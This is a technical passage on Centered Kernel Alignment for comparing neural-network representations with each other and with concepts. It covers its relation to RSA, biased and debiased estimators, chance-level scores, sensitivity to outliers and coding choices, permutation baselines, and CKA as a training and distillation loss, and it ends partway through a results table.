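Neuroscientists had faced the correspondence problem earlier, and they were already comparing representations with concepts. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to test computer models against brain recordings, but nobody could say which unit of a model corresponded to which electrode or small volume of a brain scan. In their method, RSA, researchers show both systems the same stimuli and measure how much each system's responses differ between each pair of stimuli. This gives one table of dissimilarities per system, and the researchers then correlate the tables.

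The review *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential application by Kriegeskorte and coworkers. They showed images of animate and inanimate objects to humans in a scanner and to monkeys with electrodes in the brain. This let them compare the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, across the two species.

Either table can also come from a hypothesis. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe testing a model by comparing the table it predicts with the one from a brain region. To test whether a region separates animate from inanimate things, one can make a table with 0 for two stimuli of the same kind and 1 for two of different kinds. *The Neural Representational Space of Social Memory* used a table of the social ties between twelve faces, with the lowest dissimilarity for connected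 pairs, a higher one for unconnected pairs within the same social network, and the highest for pairs from different networks. Both tables serve as concept targets, though they aren't called that.

The mathematics is nearly the same as well. The squared distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}.$$

Centering removes $K_{ii}$, which is constant along a row, and $K_{jj}$, which is constant down a column, so $HDH = -2\,HKH$. Linear CKA is therefore also the cosine between two centered tables of squared distances. RSA usually subtracts only one overall mean from each table and leaves out the diagonal, which can change the result. In the four-input example with one label and one unrelated property, linear CKA is 0.71, but the correlation between the two tables of squared distances is 0.50. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*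 (2025) treats the two methods as equivalent when RSA uses the centered form.

CKA and RSA tend to give similar but not identical results on real recordings. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain regions with both measures, and the results correlated at 0.91. Replacing the ordinary correlation in RSA with a rank correlation changed the results much less (0.99). CKA gave relatively higher values to a region on the side of the visual cortex and lower values to the early visual areas. The paper attributes this difference to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

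RSA often uses rank correlation because it depends only on the order of the dissimilarities. But ranks have no useful gradient, as Muttenthaler and colleagues point out, so a network cannot learn by gradient descent to raise a rank correlation. CKA is differentiable, so researchers could later use it as a training loss.

### Minibatch CKA

The ordinary CKA calculation requires the activations for the whole dataset to be in memory. For the layer with 98,304 activations, 10,000 test images take about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and comparing every pair of layers in a deep network requires the activations from every layer. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) uses small batches of inputs instead. With a batch size of 256, the same layer takes about 100 megabytes, and the program can discard the activations before it loads the next batch.

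For each batch $b$ they compute the two similarity matrices $K_b$ and $L_b$ and the three HSIC values. They average each of the three over all batches and only then divide:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b,L_b)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b,K_b)\;\operatorname{mean}_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(L_b,L_b)}}.$$

The ordinary estimate of HSIC would not do here, because its upward bias depends on the number of inputs and the score would change with the batch size. Nguyen and colleagues use an unbiased estimate that Song and coworkers had proposed in 2007. With $K^0$ and $L^0$ for the similarity matrices with zeros on the diagonal, it is

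$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1 = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(K^0L^0) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}K^0\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}L^0\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}K^0L^0\mathbf 1\right].$$

This quantity is an average over every set of four different inputs. In a random split into batches, each set of four is equally likely to land in the same batch, so the expected value of the average over batches equals the full-dataset value. Repeating the split brings the estimate closer to that value, and Nguyen and colleagues went through the test set ten times.

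This made it practical to compare all pairs of layers in networks with more than a hundred layers or ten times the usual width. In the largest ones, Nguyen and colleagues found long runs of consecutive layers with very high similarity, which they called the block structure. These layers share one dominant principal component, and removing it nearly eliminates the pattern. But the layers in the block were very dissimilar between two training runs of the same large network. The 99.3% success rate came from ten-layer networks, and we have no reason to expect it for the layers in these blocks.

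### One name, many scores

By 2024, "CKA" in a paper could mean any of a dozen calculations. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined the code behind five papers and needed twelve names to tell the versions apart. The versions differed in the kernel, the estimate of HSIC and whether the code returned a score or an angle. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) introduced the angular form, which takes the arccosine of CKA to give a proper distance. Huh and coworkers introduced a nearest-neighbour form, CKNNA, in 2024. *RL's Razor* (2025) defines CKNNA as using only the pairs of inputs that are among each other's $k$ nearest neighbours in both representations.

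The table applies the main versions to the four-input example.

| Version | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | nothing (ordinary estimate) | 0.71 |
| RBF CKA | Gaussian kernel, here with bandwidth 1 | 0.62 |
| Debiased CKA | unbiased estimate of HSIC | 0.50 |
| Minibatch CKA | debiased, averaged over batches (here one batch of four) | 0.50 |
| Lower-triangle CKA | centers as usual, then drops the diagonal | 0.58 |
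| CKNNA | near neighbours only (here $k = 3$, without the diagonal) | 0.58 |
| Angular CKA | arccosine of linear CKA, in radians | 0.79 |
| CKA distance | 1 minus linear CKA | 0.29 |

With $k = 3$, every other input counts as a neighbour, so CKNNA includes all pairs. *RL's Razor* states that it then reduces to standard CKA, but this is true only if the diagonal is included too. Otherwise it reduces to the lower-triangle version, which is 0.58 here instead of 0.71.

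Using only four inputs exaggerates the gaps between the estimates, but Cloos and colleagues found that the versions also disagree on larger datasets. They generated random datasets of 40 inputs and 20 features, added increasing amounts of noise to a copy of each, and scored the original against the noisy copy. The versions gave different results for the same pair, and no simple rescaling turned one into another, except that taking the cosine of the arccosine version recovers the score. They knew of no similar conversion from the ordinary estimate to the unbiased one.

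A reported score for a concept is therefore hard to interpret without the kernel, the estimate and the scale. The 0.79 in the table is the same result as the 0.71 in the first row, but on a scale where 0 means identical, so it could be mistaken for the best match.

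## From 2021: what changes the score without changing what is encoded

Using fewer inputs, including a few outliers, taking the inputs from another dataset or coding the concept differently can each change a CKA score greatly, even when the network and the concept stay the same. Since about 2021, researchers have worked out how large these effects are and what to do about them.

### How high two unrelated matrices can score

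Fill two matrices $X$ and $Y$ with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. Both have $n$ rows, and they have $p$ and $q$ columns. They have nothing to do with each other, but their linear CKA is not 0. Each entry of $X^{\top}Y$ is a sum of $n$ random products. That sum is 0 on average, but its square is $n$ on average, and CKA adds up squares:

$$\mathrm{E}\,\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2 = npq.$$

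In $X^{\top}X$, the $p$ diagonal entries are each close to $n$, and the other entries, roughly $p^2$ of them, have an average square of $n$. So

$$\|X^{\top}X\|_F^2 \approx pn^2 + p^2n = np(n+p),$$

and $Y$ gives the same expression with $q$ in place of $p$. Dividing the first result by the two norms gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{pq}{(p+n)(q+n)}}.$$

For two layers of 1,000 units, the chance score is about 0.91 with 100 inputs and about 0.09 with 10,000. A single random concept column compared with a 1,000-unit layer also scores about 0.09, but with only 100 inputs.

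Real activations are correlated, so a layer's width overstates how many directions it really uses. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact chance score for real data, which statisticians already knew for the RV coefficient, an older name for linear CKA. It uses the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\tilde K) = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\tilde K)^2}{\|\tilde K\|_F^2}.$$

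This equals $r$ for a representation with $r$ equally strong principal components, and is close to 1 if one component dominates. Now shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input gets some other input's concept value. Averaged over all possible orders, $\tilde L$ becomes $H$ times $\mathrm{tr}(\tilde L)/(n-1)$, and the average score is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(\tilde K)\,\mathrm{PR}(\tilde L)}}{n-1}.$$

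The four-input example from the first section confirms this. The representation there has two equally strong directions and the label has one, so the chance score is $\sqrt2/3$, or 0.47. The three ways to split four inputs into two pairs score 0.71, 0.71 and 0, which average 0.47. The label's score of 0.71 is therefore only 0.24 above chance.

A yes/no label always has a participation ratio of 1, which keeps its chance score low, but its real score is often low too. If the label lies along one of $r$ equally strong directions, it scores $1/\sqrt r$, against a chance score of $\sqrt r/(n-1)$. With $r = 100$ and 101 inputs, both scores are 0.1, and every possible labelling of the inputs gets the same score as the real concept. With 10,001 inputs, the chance score drops to 0.001 while the concept still scores 0.1. The number of inputs therefore has to be much larger than the effective dimension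 of the layer to distinguish a real concept from chance.

### The debiased estimate

The upward bias comes from the diagonals of the two similarity matrices, which hold each input's similarity to itself. These values are large and positive whether or not the two matrices are related. Debiased CKA replaces all three HSIC values in the formula with the unbiased estimate that minibatch CKA uses, which leaves out the diagonals and adjusts the averages to match. Shi and colleagues prove that the average of debiased CKA over all shuffles is exactly 0.

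Debiased scores range from −1 to 1. In the four-input example, the three splits score 0.50, 0.50 and −1. A negative score means that the match is worse than a shuffle would give on average. It doesn't mean that the layer encodes the concept in reverse, because swapping the two labels leaves $yy^{\top}$ unchanged.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested both estimates on random matrices and on brain recordings. They fixed one random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 columns and compared it with others of 10 to 250,000 columns. The ordinary score, calculated with the formula above, rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range, while the debiased score stayed near 0 in their test.

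The recordings came from people looking at photographs of objects, 720 for functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 1,854 for MEG, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. Murphy and colleagues compared the layers of two image networks with recordings matched to the correct photographs, shuffled recordings, and random numbers. Random numbers scored high under the ordinary estimate. Correctly matched MRI data scored only slightly above shuffled data, and for MEG there was no difference. The debiased score was about 0 for random numbers, shuffled data and the real MEG data, and small but positive for the real MRI data. It also reproduced a pattern from earlier work, in which early visual regions resemble early layers and later regions resemble later ones.

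The ordinary estimate is especially misleading for ranking brain regions because they differ in size. The MRI data had, on average, 112 measurement points in one face-selective region and 997 in the primary visual cortex. Random data of the same sizes, compared with a very wide layer on 720 images, would score about 0.37 and 0.76.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that the ordinary score partly reflects a general structure that brain recordings share. Shi and colleagues' formula makes this explanation unnecessary. Shuffling leaves the effective dimension of the recordings unchanged, so shuffled data have the same chance score as the real data. Random numbers have a different effective dimension and so a different chance score.

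### A few inputs can decide the score

The blocks of near-identical layers in very large networks share one dominant component, which *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* traces to a small group of images. Most images lie near zero along this component, but a few lie orders of magnitude further out than the median. These few had blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another, which is why the blocks looked so different from run to run. When the researchers left out the most extreme 10% of images, the block disappeared in all three runs they examined, and in one of those runs leaving out 1% was enough.

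In a layer like this, a concept's score approaches its squared correlation with "has a blue background". If only 1% of the images have that background, a yes/no label that splits the images evenly can't score much above 0.01, however well the layer encodes it.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out the general case. Take a centered representation, copy it, and move some of the inputs in the copy a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

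$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of the unmoved inputs}\|^2}{\text{mean squared length of all inputs}}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}},$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of inputs that stayed put. The formula has a simple reading. Once the moved inputs are far away, the copy's similarity matrix records almost nothing except which inputs moved. The limit is therefore the score of the original representation against the yes/no concept "this input moved".

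Moving a single input's representation far enough can bring the CKA between the original and altered representations close to zero. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and an input of average length, the score approaches 0.001 as that input moves farther away, even though the other 9,999 stay in place.

To test this on a trained network, Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and fitted a linear classifier with about 91% accuracy. They then shifted the activations of one class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell towards 0, while a single linear classifier still classified over 90% of the images correctly in both sets. Shifting the activations of just one image also lowered CKA drastically, but required a much larger shift.

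The same shift would lower a concept's score. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals and four are vehicles. If the representations of cat images moved very far from the rest, the score for "animal" would approach the squared correlation between "cat" and "animal", which is about 0.07. A linear predictor that gave no weight to the direction of the shift could still separate animals from vehicles as well as before.

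Davari and colleagues also trained a network to change the CKA between its layers while preserving its outputs. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. Accuracy was 85.4% both when they raised the CKA between the first and last layers and when they lowered it between all layers. Other networks, trained so that their table of layer-to-layer scores formed a picture of a Christmas tree or a carrot, had accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network trained to make all layers similar, a group of images from a single class had moved away from the rest, although the training did not require this.

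Davari and colleagues point out that such shifts may never occur in many applications, and they made the ones in the first experiment by hand. But the blue backgrounds arose in ordinary training. An easy way to check for them is to plot the inputs along the first principal component and recompute the score twice, once without the most extreme 1% of inputs and once without the most extreme 10%.

### Measures that use only the order of distances

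An RBF kernel does not solve the problem by itself. When Davari and colleagues placed 10,000 points in each of two neighbouring cubes and moved one cube away, RBF CKA dropped below 0.2 along with linear CKA. RBF CKA stayed stable only with a narrow bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, which had lowered accuracy in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test.

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, use only the order of the distances between inputs, not their sizes. For three inputs A, B and C, their triplet index checks in each representation whether A is closer to B than to C. The score is the share of triplets on which the two representations agree. If ties are rare, unrelated representations score 1/2, regardless of their width or the number of inputs.

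An outlier can change only the triplets that contain it. If 1% of the inputs move to arbitrary positions, about 97% of the triplets ($0.99^3$) contain none of them, so the index changes by at most 0.03. Soares and colleagues prove this bound and a similar one, 0.04, for an index that compares the distances within two separate pairs.

Nearest-neighbour measures, which count how many of an input's $k$ closest neighbours are the same in both representations, have no such guarantee. A distant outlier hardly affects them, but inputs near the mean can. In high-dimensional data, points tend to lie further from each other than from their common mean. If ten inputs out of 10,000 move to the mean in one representation, they can become the ten nearest neighbours of all the others, and the overlap at $k=10$ drops to nearly 0. The triplet index would change by at most 0.003, and linear CKA would also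 barely change, since inputs at the mean contribute almost nothing to it.

The overlap also depends on the number of inputs. When Shi and colleagues compared vision and language models on captioned photographs at $k=10$, the median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 photographs to 0.0085 with 16,384.

Nearest-neighbor and triplet measures are poorly suited to a yes/no concept. All inputs with the same label are equally close to each other, so the concept doesn't determine which ten are nearest. If the labels are evenly split, half of all triplets are ties in the concept. The triplet index counts these as disagreements unless the representation has the same ties, so a layer that separates the two labels perfectly can score only 0.5, while an unrelated layer scores 0.25.

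### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two photographs with similar pixels usually produce similar activations in the first layers of any network, trained or not. Two networks can therefore arrange the inputs alike just because they received the same inputs. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every parameter of a trained one. The CKA between their first layers on 20 images was 0.99. A trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar images scored 0.95, although they should have more in common than the two random networks.

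Their remedy is to subtract the part of each similarity matrix that the inputs predict. If $K_0$ is the similarity matrix of the raw inputs, they compute

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K_0,$$

with $\hat\alpha$ chosen to make the remainder as small as possible. The result may have negative eigenvalues, so they remove these and rescale before calculating CKA. The random pair then scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. (With 20 images and the ordinary estimate, chance may account for a good part of all four scores.)

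A larger test used 50 pairs of random networks and 50 pairs of trained ones. Averaged over the network's blocks, 24% of the trained pairs scored clearly above the random pairs with ordinary CKA, compared with 50% with the corrected version. In the third and fourth blocks, every trained pair scored clearly above the random pairs with the corrected version, but none did with ordinary CKA. Deeper in the network, neither version separated the two groups.

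Davari and colleagues saw the same effect in the early layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10. These layers scored as very similar to those of an untrained network and to those of a network that had memorised random labels. But the filters in the three networks looked nothing alike, and linear probes showed that the layers were not equally useful.

When the target is a concept, the correction can remove too much. Electricity readings from the same hour of the day resemble each other, so subtracting the input similarities would also remove part of what the layer encodes about the hour. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that in some neuroscience applications the structure of the inputs is worth keeping. A safer approach is to score the raw inputs and an untrained network against the concept as well. If the raw inputs and the layer both score 0.4, we can't tell from the layer's score what training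 did.

### From one dataset to another

CKA weights each direction in a representation by its variance, which depends on the inputs a researcher picks. A different dataset can therefore change a concept's score even when the concept remains just as decodable.

Cui and colleagues measured how often CKA orders networks correctly when the input images change. They made six copies of a trained network with increasing amounts of noise in the parameters. Whatever the images, a copy with less noise should score closer to the original than the next noisier one. Across 19 kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, such as those with blur or altered contrast, ordinary CKA reliably gave the right order in only 18% of cases. On different images of the same kind, it did so in 65%. Their correction raised these figures to 29% and 80%.

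*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) attributes the consistency of such comparisons to what the networks were trained to do. Ciernik and coworkers also checked how much the scores vary within one dataset by drawing 500 random subsets of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. With 10,000 images per subset, ten for each class, linear CKA was stable for all pairs of models. RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth still varied slightly more at 30,000 images. A score that is stable across subsets of one dataset can still change on photographs from another source.

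### Relabelling and rescaling

The coding of the concept can matter as much as the choice of inputs. Suppose a unit has activations 1, 2 and 3 for three equally common categories. Coding the categories as 1, 2 and 3 in the concept target gives a score of 1. Coding them as 2, 1 and 3 gives 0.25, although the numbers are only names. With one yes/no column per category, the score is 0.71 in any order, because reordering the columns is an orthogonal transformation.

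*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) describes a similar failure in a study of how a network's output responds to changes in its input. Relabeling the outputs without merging any labels loses no information, so mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, did not change. Linear CKA, however, fell as if the relationship had disappeared.

Rescaling has the same effect on the representation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of representations that an invertible linear map turns into each other, but whose CKA is only

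$$\frac{2M}{M^2+1}.$$

This can be arbitrarily close to 0, since $M$ can be any size. At $M=99$ it is 0.02, the same value as for the two stretched systems in the first section.

### Shuffling the concept

A permutation baseline shows what a score would be if the layer and the concept were unrelated. It needs no formula and works for every version of CKA. Keep the representation as it is, shuffle the rows of the concept target, recompute the score, and repeat this a few hundred times. The shuffling only reorders the concept's similarity matrix, so the denominator stays the same and the program has to recompute only the numerator. With $N$ shuffles, the p-value is

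$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled scores} \ge \text{real score}\}}{N+1}.$$

With 200 shuffles it cannot go below 1/201, or 0.005.

A researcher who scores every layer and reports the best one needs a stricter baseline, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows this with random "models", whose best score was clearly higher with 128 layers than with 2. To correct for this, the researcher can apply the same shuffle to all layers, record the best score, repeat this with new shuffles, and compare the real best score with the recorded ones. Correcting each layer separately and then taking the maximum still leaves some inflation.

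Shuffling is also valid only if every order of the inputs would be equally likely when there is no relationship. This isn't true of a time series, because neighbouring readings resemble each other. Shuffling them separates similar readings and can make the chance scores too low. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends restricted shuffles that keep neighbouring readings together.

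For the hour of the day, one option for a restricted shuffle is to shift the clock by a different random amount each day. This preserves the progression within a day but breaks its link to the actual time. Shifting all the hours by the same amount doesn't work, because it only rotates the two clock-face columns and leaves linear CKA unchanged. Exchanging whole days also changes nothing, because the hours are the same every day.

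### The dispute over calibrated scores

In 2024, Huh and coworkers proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learns from images and another from text. One piece of evidence is that CKA between vision and language models rises with model size. But larger models also have more layers and wider ones, and both raise the score expected by chance.

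*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tests how much of the rise is due to chance. It compares 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, takes the best score over all pairs of layers, and calibrates it:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, so $s_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is 0 for any score at or below $\tau$ and 1 for a perfect match. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but finds little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

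Shi and colleagues argue that calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold $\tau$ depends on the layers with the largest effective dimension, which need not be the layers with the best score. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.35 with a threshold of 0.20. The large model scores higher before calibration, but afterwards the small model scores 0.22 and the large one 0.19.

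They tested this on four families of language models, using the rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA with vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. Debiased CKA has a chance score of 0 in every layer, and calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families.

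This makes convergence an open question again. Two of the model families had only three sizes, too few for a significant trend. The result also depends on how the activations are prepared. In BLOOMZ, a different normalisation changed the mid-depth trend from 0.70 to −1.00.

Shi and colleagues raise another objection to comparing CKA with nearest-neighbour overlap. If two models rank all distances in the same order but one compresses the long distances, their nearest neighbours are the same but CKA is lower. In an idealised model of training, they prove that two common training objectives lead to distances $D$ and $2(1-e^{-D/2t})$, where $t$ is a constant. The second rises whenever the first does, so the order is identical, but CKA stays below 1 however much data there is. This hardly matters in real vision and language models. In the typical pair, allowing any rising curve instead of a straight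 line explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch in distances. For a concept target, though, the researcher chooses the scale. Income and the logarithm of income will generally get different scores, even though they put people in the same order.

### What to report with a score

A CKA score for a concept needs to be reported with at least the variant of CKA (the kernel, the estimator and the coding of the concept), the number of inputs, the dimensions of the layer and the concept, the shuffled baseline and some measure of uncertainty. Effective dimension is more useful than width alone because it determines the chance score of the ordinary estimator.

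To estimate the uncertainty of the score, one can recompute it on many random subsets of the inputs. No subset should contain the same input twice, because a repeated input puts a self-similarity off the diagonal of the similarity matrix, where the debiased estimate does not remove it.

A sufficient report might give a linear debiased CKA of 0.12, measured on 2,000 inputs, between a 512-unit layer with an effective dimension of 40 and a single-column yes/no label. It would also include that none of 1,000 shuffles scored above 0.004 and that random halves of the data scored between 0.11 and 0.13. If it included a score of 0.03 for the raw inputs, a reader could also tell that most of the 0.12 did not come from the inputs themselves.

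## From 2020: the score as a training loss

CKA can help train a network as well as measure one. The score changes smoothly with the activations, so a program can calculate how a small change in each activation would affect it. Researchers have tried to raise kernel alignment scores since the measure began in 2001, when Cristianini and colleagues reweighted a kernel to do so. Around 2020, researchers began raising the score by adjusting a neural network's weights. *Semantically-Conditioned Negative Samples for Efficient Contrastive Learning* (2021), an early example, used CKA to make one network's representations resemble another's.

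### One training step

The usual form of the loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + w\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\bigr).$$

The first term is the network's ordinary loss, such as its classification error. The second is the CKA loss, which falls as the representation $X$ of a chosen layer becomes more similar to a fixed target $Y$. The weight $w$ sets how much the second term counts. Each training step works on a small batch of inputs:

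1. Run the network on $n$ inputs, and keep the activations $X$ of the chosen layer as well as the output.
2. Get the target $Y$ for the same inputs in the same order, either from a table of concept values or by running a second network whose weights stay fixed.
3. Center the columns of both matrices and compute 1 minus CKA.
4. Multiply this by $w$ and add the task loss.
5. Work backwards from the total to find the gradient, which gives the effect of each weight on the loss. The gradient of the CKA term enters at $X$, continues into the earlier layers, and stops at $Y$.
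6. Change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then take the next batch.

The gradient has to stop at $Y$ because training could otherwise raise the score by changing the target. For example, two networks that both collapsed onto the same single direction would score 1. The layers after $X$ also get no gradient from the CKA term. The term changes their input, but only the task loss trains them to use that input.

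### What the gradient does

Write $K$ and $L$ for the centered similarity matrices of the representation and the target. Differentiating the score gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CKA}}{\partial K} = \frac{L}{\|K\|_F\|L\|_F} - \mathrm{CKA}\cdot\frac{K}{\|K\|_F^2}.$$

Training moves $K$ in this direction. The first term adds some of the target's similarity matrix, so inputs that are alike in the target become more alike in the representation. The second term subtracts some of the representation's own similarity matrix, which shrinks the representation's directions, the strongest ones most. On balance, directions that are strong in the target grow and those missing from it shrink. When $K$ is a multiple of $L$, the two terms cancel.

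The earlier example with two units shows how large these effects are. One unit carries the concept $y$ at scale $a$, and the other carries an unrelated property $z$ at scale $b$. The score is $a^2/\sqrt{a^4+b^4}$, and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CKA}}{\partial a} = \frac{2ab^4}{(a^4+b^4)^{3/2}}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CKA}}{\partial b} = -\frac{2a^2b^3}{(a^4+b^4)^{3/2}}.$$

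| $b$ (with $a = 1$) | CKA | Gradient on $a$ | Gradient on $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.11 | −0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0002 | −0.002 |

The push against the unrelated property is strongest when the two scales are equal. It weakens quickly as $b$ shrinks. For small $b$ it is close to $-2b^3$, so halving $b$ makes it eight times weaker. If plain gradient descent adjusts only $b$, each tenfold reduction takes about a hundred times as many steps as the one before. Adam, a common training algorithm, reduces this slowdown by rescaling each gradient by its recent size. In the last row, the score is almost perfect, but dividing the second unit by 0.1 still recovers $z$ exactly.

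The top row shows a different problem. When the concept is faint, the gradient on $a$ is also small, and at $a = 0$ it is zero. The CKA loss can therefore amplify a trace of the concept in a layer, but it can't introduce the concept where it is absent.

### Comparison with squared error and a probe's loss

The CKA loss is itself a squared error, but between similarity matrices:

$$1-\mathrm{CKA} = \frac12\left\|\frac{K}{\|K\|_F}-\frac{L}{\|L\|_F}\right\|_F^2.$$

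Both matrices are $n \times n$, so $X$ and $Y$ can have different numbers of columns. *MIPIC* (Phung, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trains text embeddings whose first few numbers can also be used on their own. Its CKA loss compares, for example, the first 16 columns of a layer with all 768. Another term matches attention scores, which requires learning a matrix that turns 16 columns into 768.

The squared error $\|X-Y\|_F^2$ requires $X$ and $Y$ to have the same number of columns and sets a target value for every activation. The CKA loss lets the representation shift, rotate and change its overall scale, and the next layer can adapt its weights to however the concept is represented.

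A third choice is to train a linear probe together with the network and use its prediction error as the loss. Researchers in effect do the same when they learn a projection to match the columns of $X$ to those of $Y$. The probe's loss makes the concept decodable but does not constrain anything else in the layer. In the example with two units, the three losses differ as follows, where squared error is measured against the target $(y, 0)$ and averaged over the inputs.

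| Loss | Where it is lowest | Push on $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $a = 1$, $b = 0$ | $-2b$ |
| Probe's prediction error | any $a$ except 0, any $b$ | 0 |
| 1 minus CKA | any $a$ except 0, $b = 0$ | $-2a^2b^3/(a^4+b^4)^{3/2}$ |

A probe's loss is better if the layer should make a concept available and still carry other information. The CKA loss suits a layer that should contain the concept and little else. If the task requires other information from that layer, the two parts of the total loss conflict, and $w$ sets the balance between them.

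### The effect of batch size

With a batch of two inputs, linear CKA is always 1. Centering puts the two inputs at equal distances on either side of their mean, so both similarity matrices are multiples of the same matrix. The loss and its gradient are therefore both zero.

Adding a few inputs to a tiny batch is of limited help, because the chance score of the ordinary estimate stays high and rises with a layer's effective dimension. If the target has many columns, training can therefore raise the score just by spreading the inputs evenly apart. The unbiased estimate of HSIC removes this incentive but needs at least four inputs.

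Small batches are common in object detection, where the images are large and a graphics processor (GPU) often handles only two or four at a time. In *Rethinking Centered Kernel Alignment in Knowledge Distillation*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a small detector to resemble a larger one. The small detector's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 37.4 when trained without the larger one and 36.4 with a CKA loss that compared whole images. They then cut each layer's activations into patches and compared those instead, which raised the score to 40.3, close to the larger detector's 41.0.

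Patches account for most of that, since they also helped other losses. Matching the detectors' outputs gave 37.2 without patches and 39.3 with them. A correlation-based loss called DIST reached 40.2 with patches, only 0.1 below the CKA loss.

Another problem is that a rare concept label may be missing from a batch, which leaves the score undefined. If 1% of inputs have the label, this happens in about 53% of batches of 64 and about 8% of batches of 256. Subramaniam and colleagues used batches of 256 and expected larger ones to do better if memory allowed.

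### Distillation from a teacher network

The detector experiment used knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to imitate a larger teacher. The standard method trains the student to match the teacher's outputs. A CKA loss can also train it to match the teacher's hidden layers, even when the student's layers are narrower.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with nine teacher-student pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. They applied the loss to hidden activations and to outputs, comparing the outputs across images and across classes. In one pair, the teacher had an accuracy of 74.3%, and the student reached 69.1% when trained without the teacher. Standard distillation raised the student's accuracy to 70.7%, a CKA loss on hidden activations alone raised it to 71.5%, and all the CKA terms together raised it to 72.3%. Their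 full method beat every competitor in four of the nine pairs.

Their explanation for the success is less convincing. They argue that raising CKA reduces an upper bound on the difference between the teacher's average similarity and the student's. But centering makes both averages zero, so that difference is zero whatever the student learns.

Some of the resemblance may also arise without a CKA loss. According to *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a student that reproduces the teacher's outputs exactly must also reproduce the similarities between those outputs. It would also reproduce the similarities in the last hidden layer if both networks' final weight matrices were orthogonal, but an image classifier's matrix can't be, because it maps many units to fewer classes. The paper still reports similar hidden layers after ordinary distillation, but doesn't explain the cause. A fair test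 of the CKA loss therefore compares output distillation with and without it.

Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025) report such a test in *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*. Their teacher was BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, and their student had 6 layers. They matched only the middle layers, using either the CKA loss or the Procrustes distance, which is the distance left between two sets of points after one is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. The tasks were judging grammar (CoLA), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) and recognising paraphrases (MRPC).

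| Training signal for the student | CoLA | RTE | MRPC |
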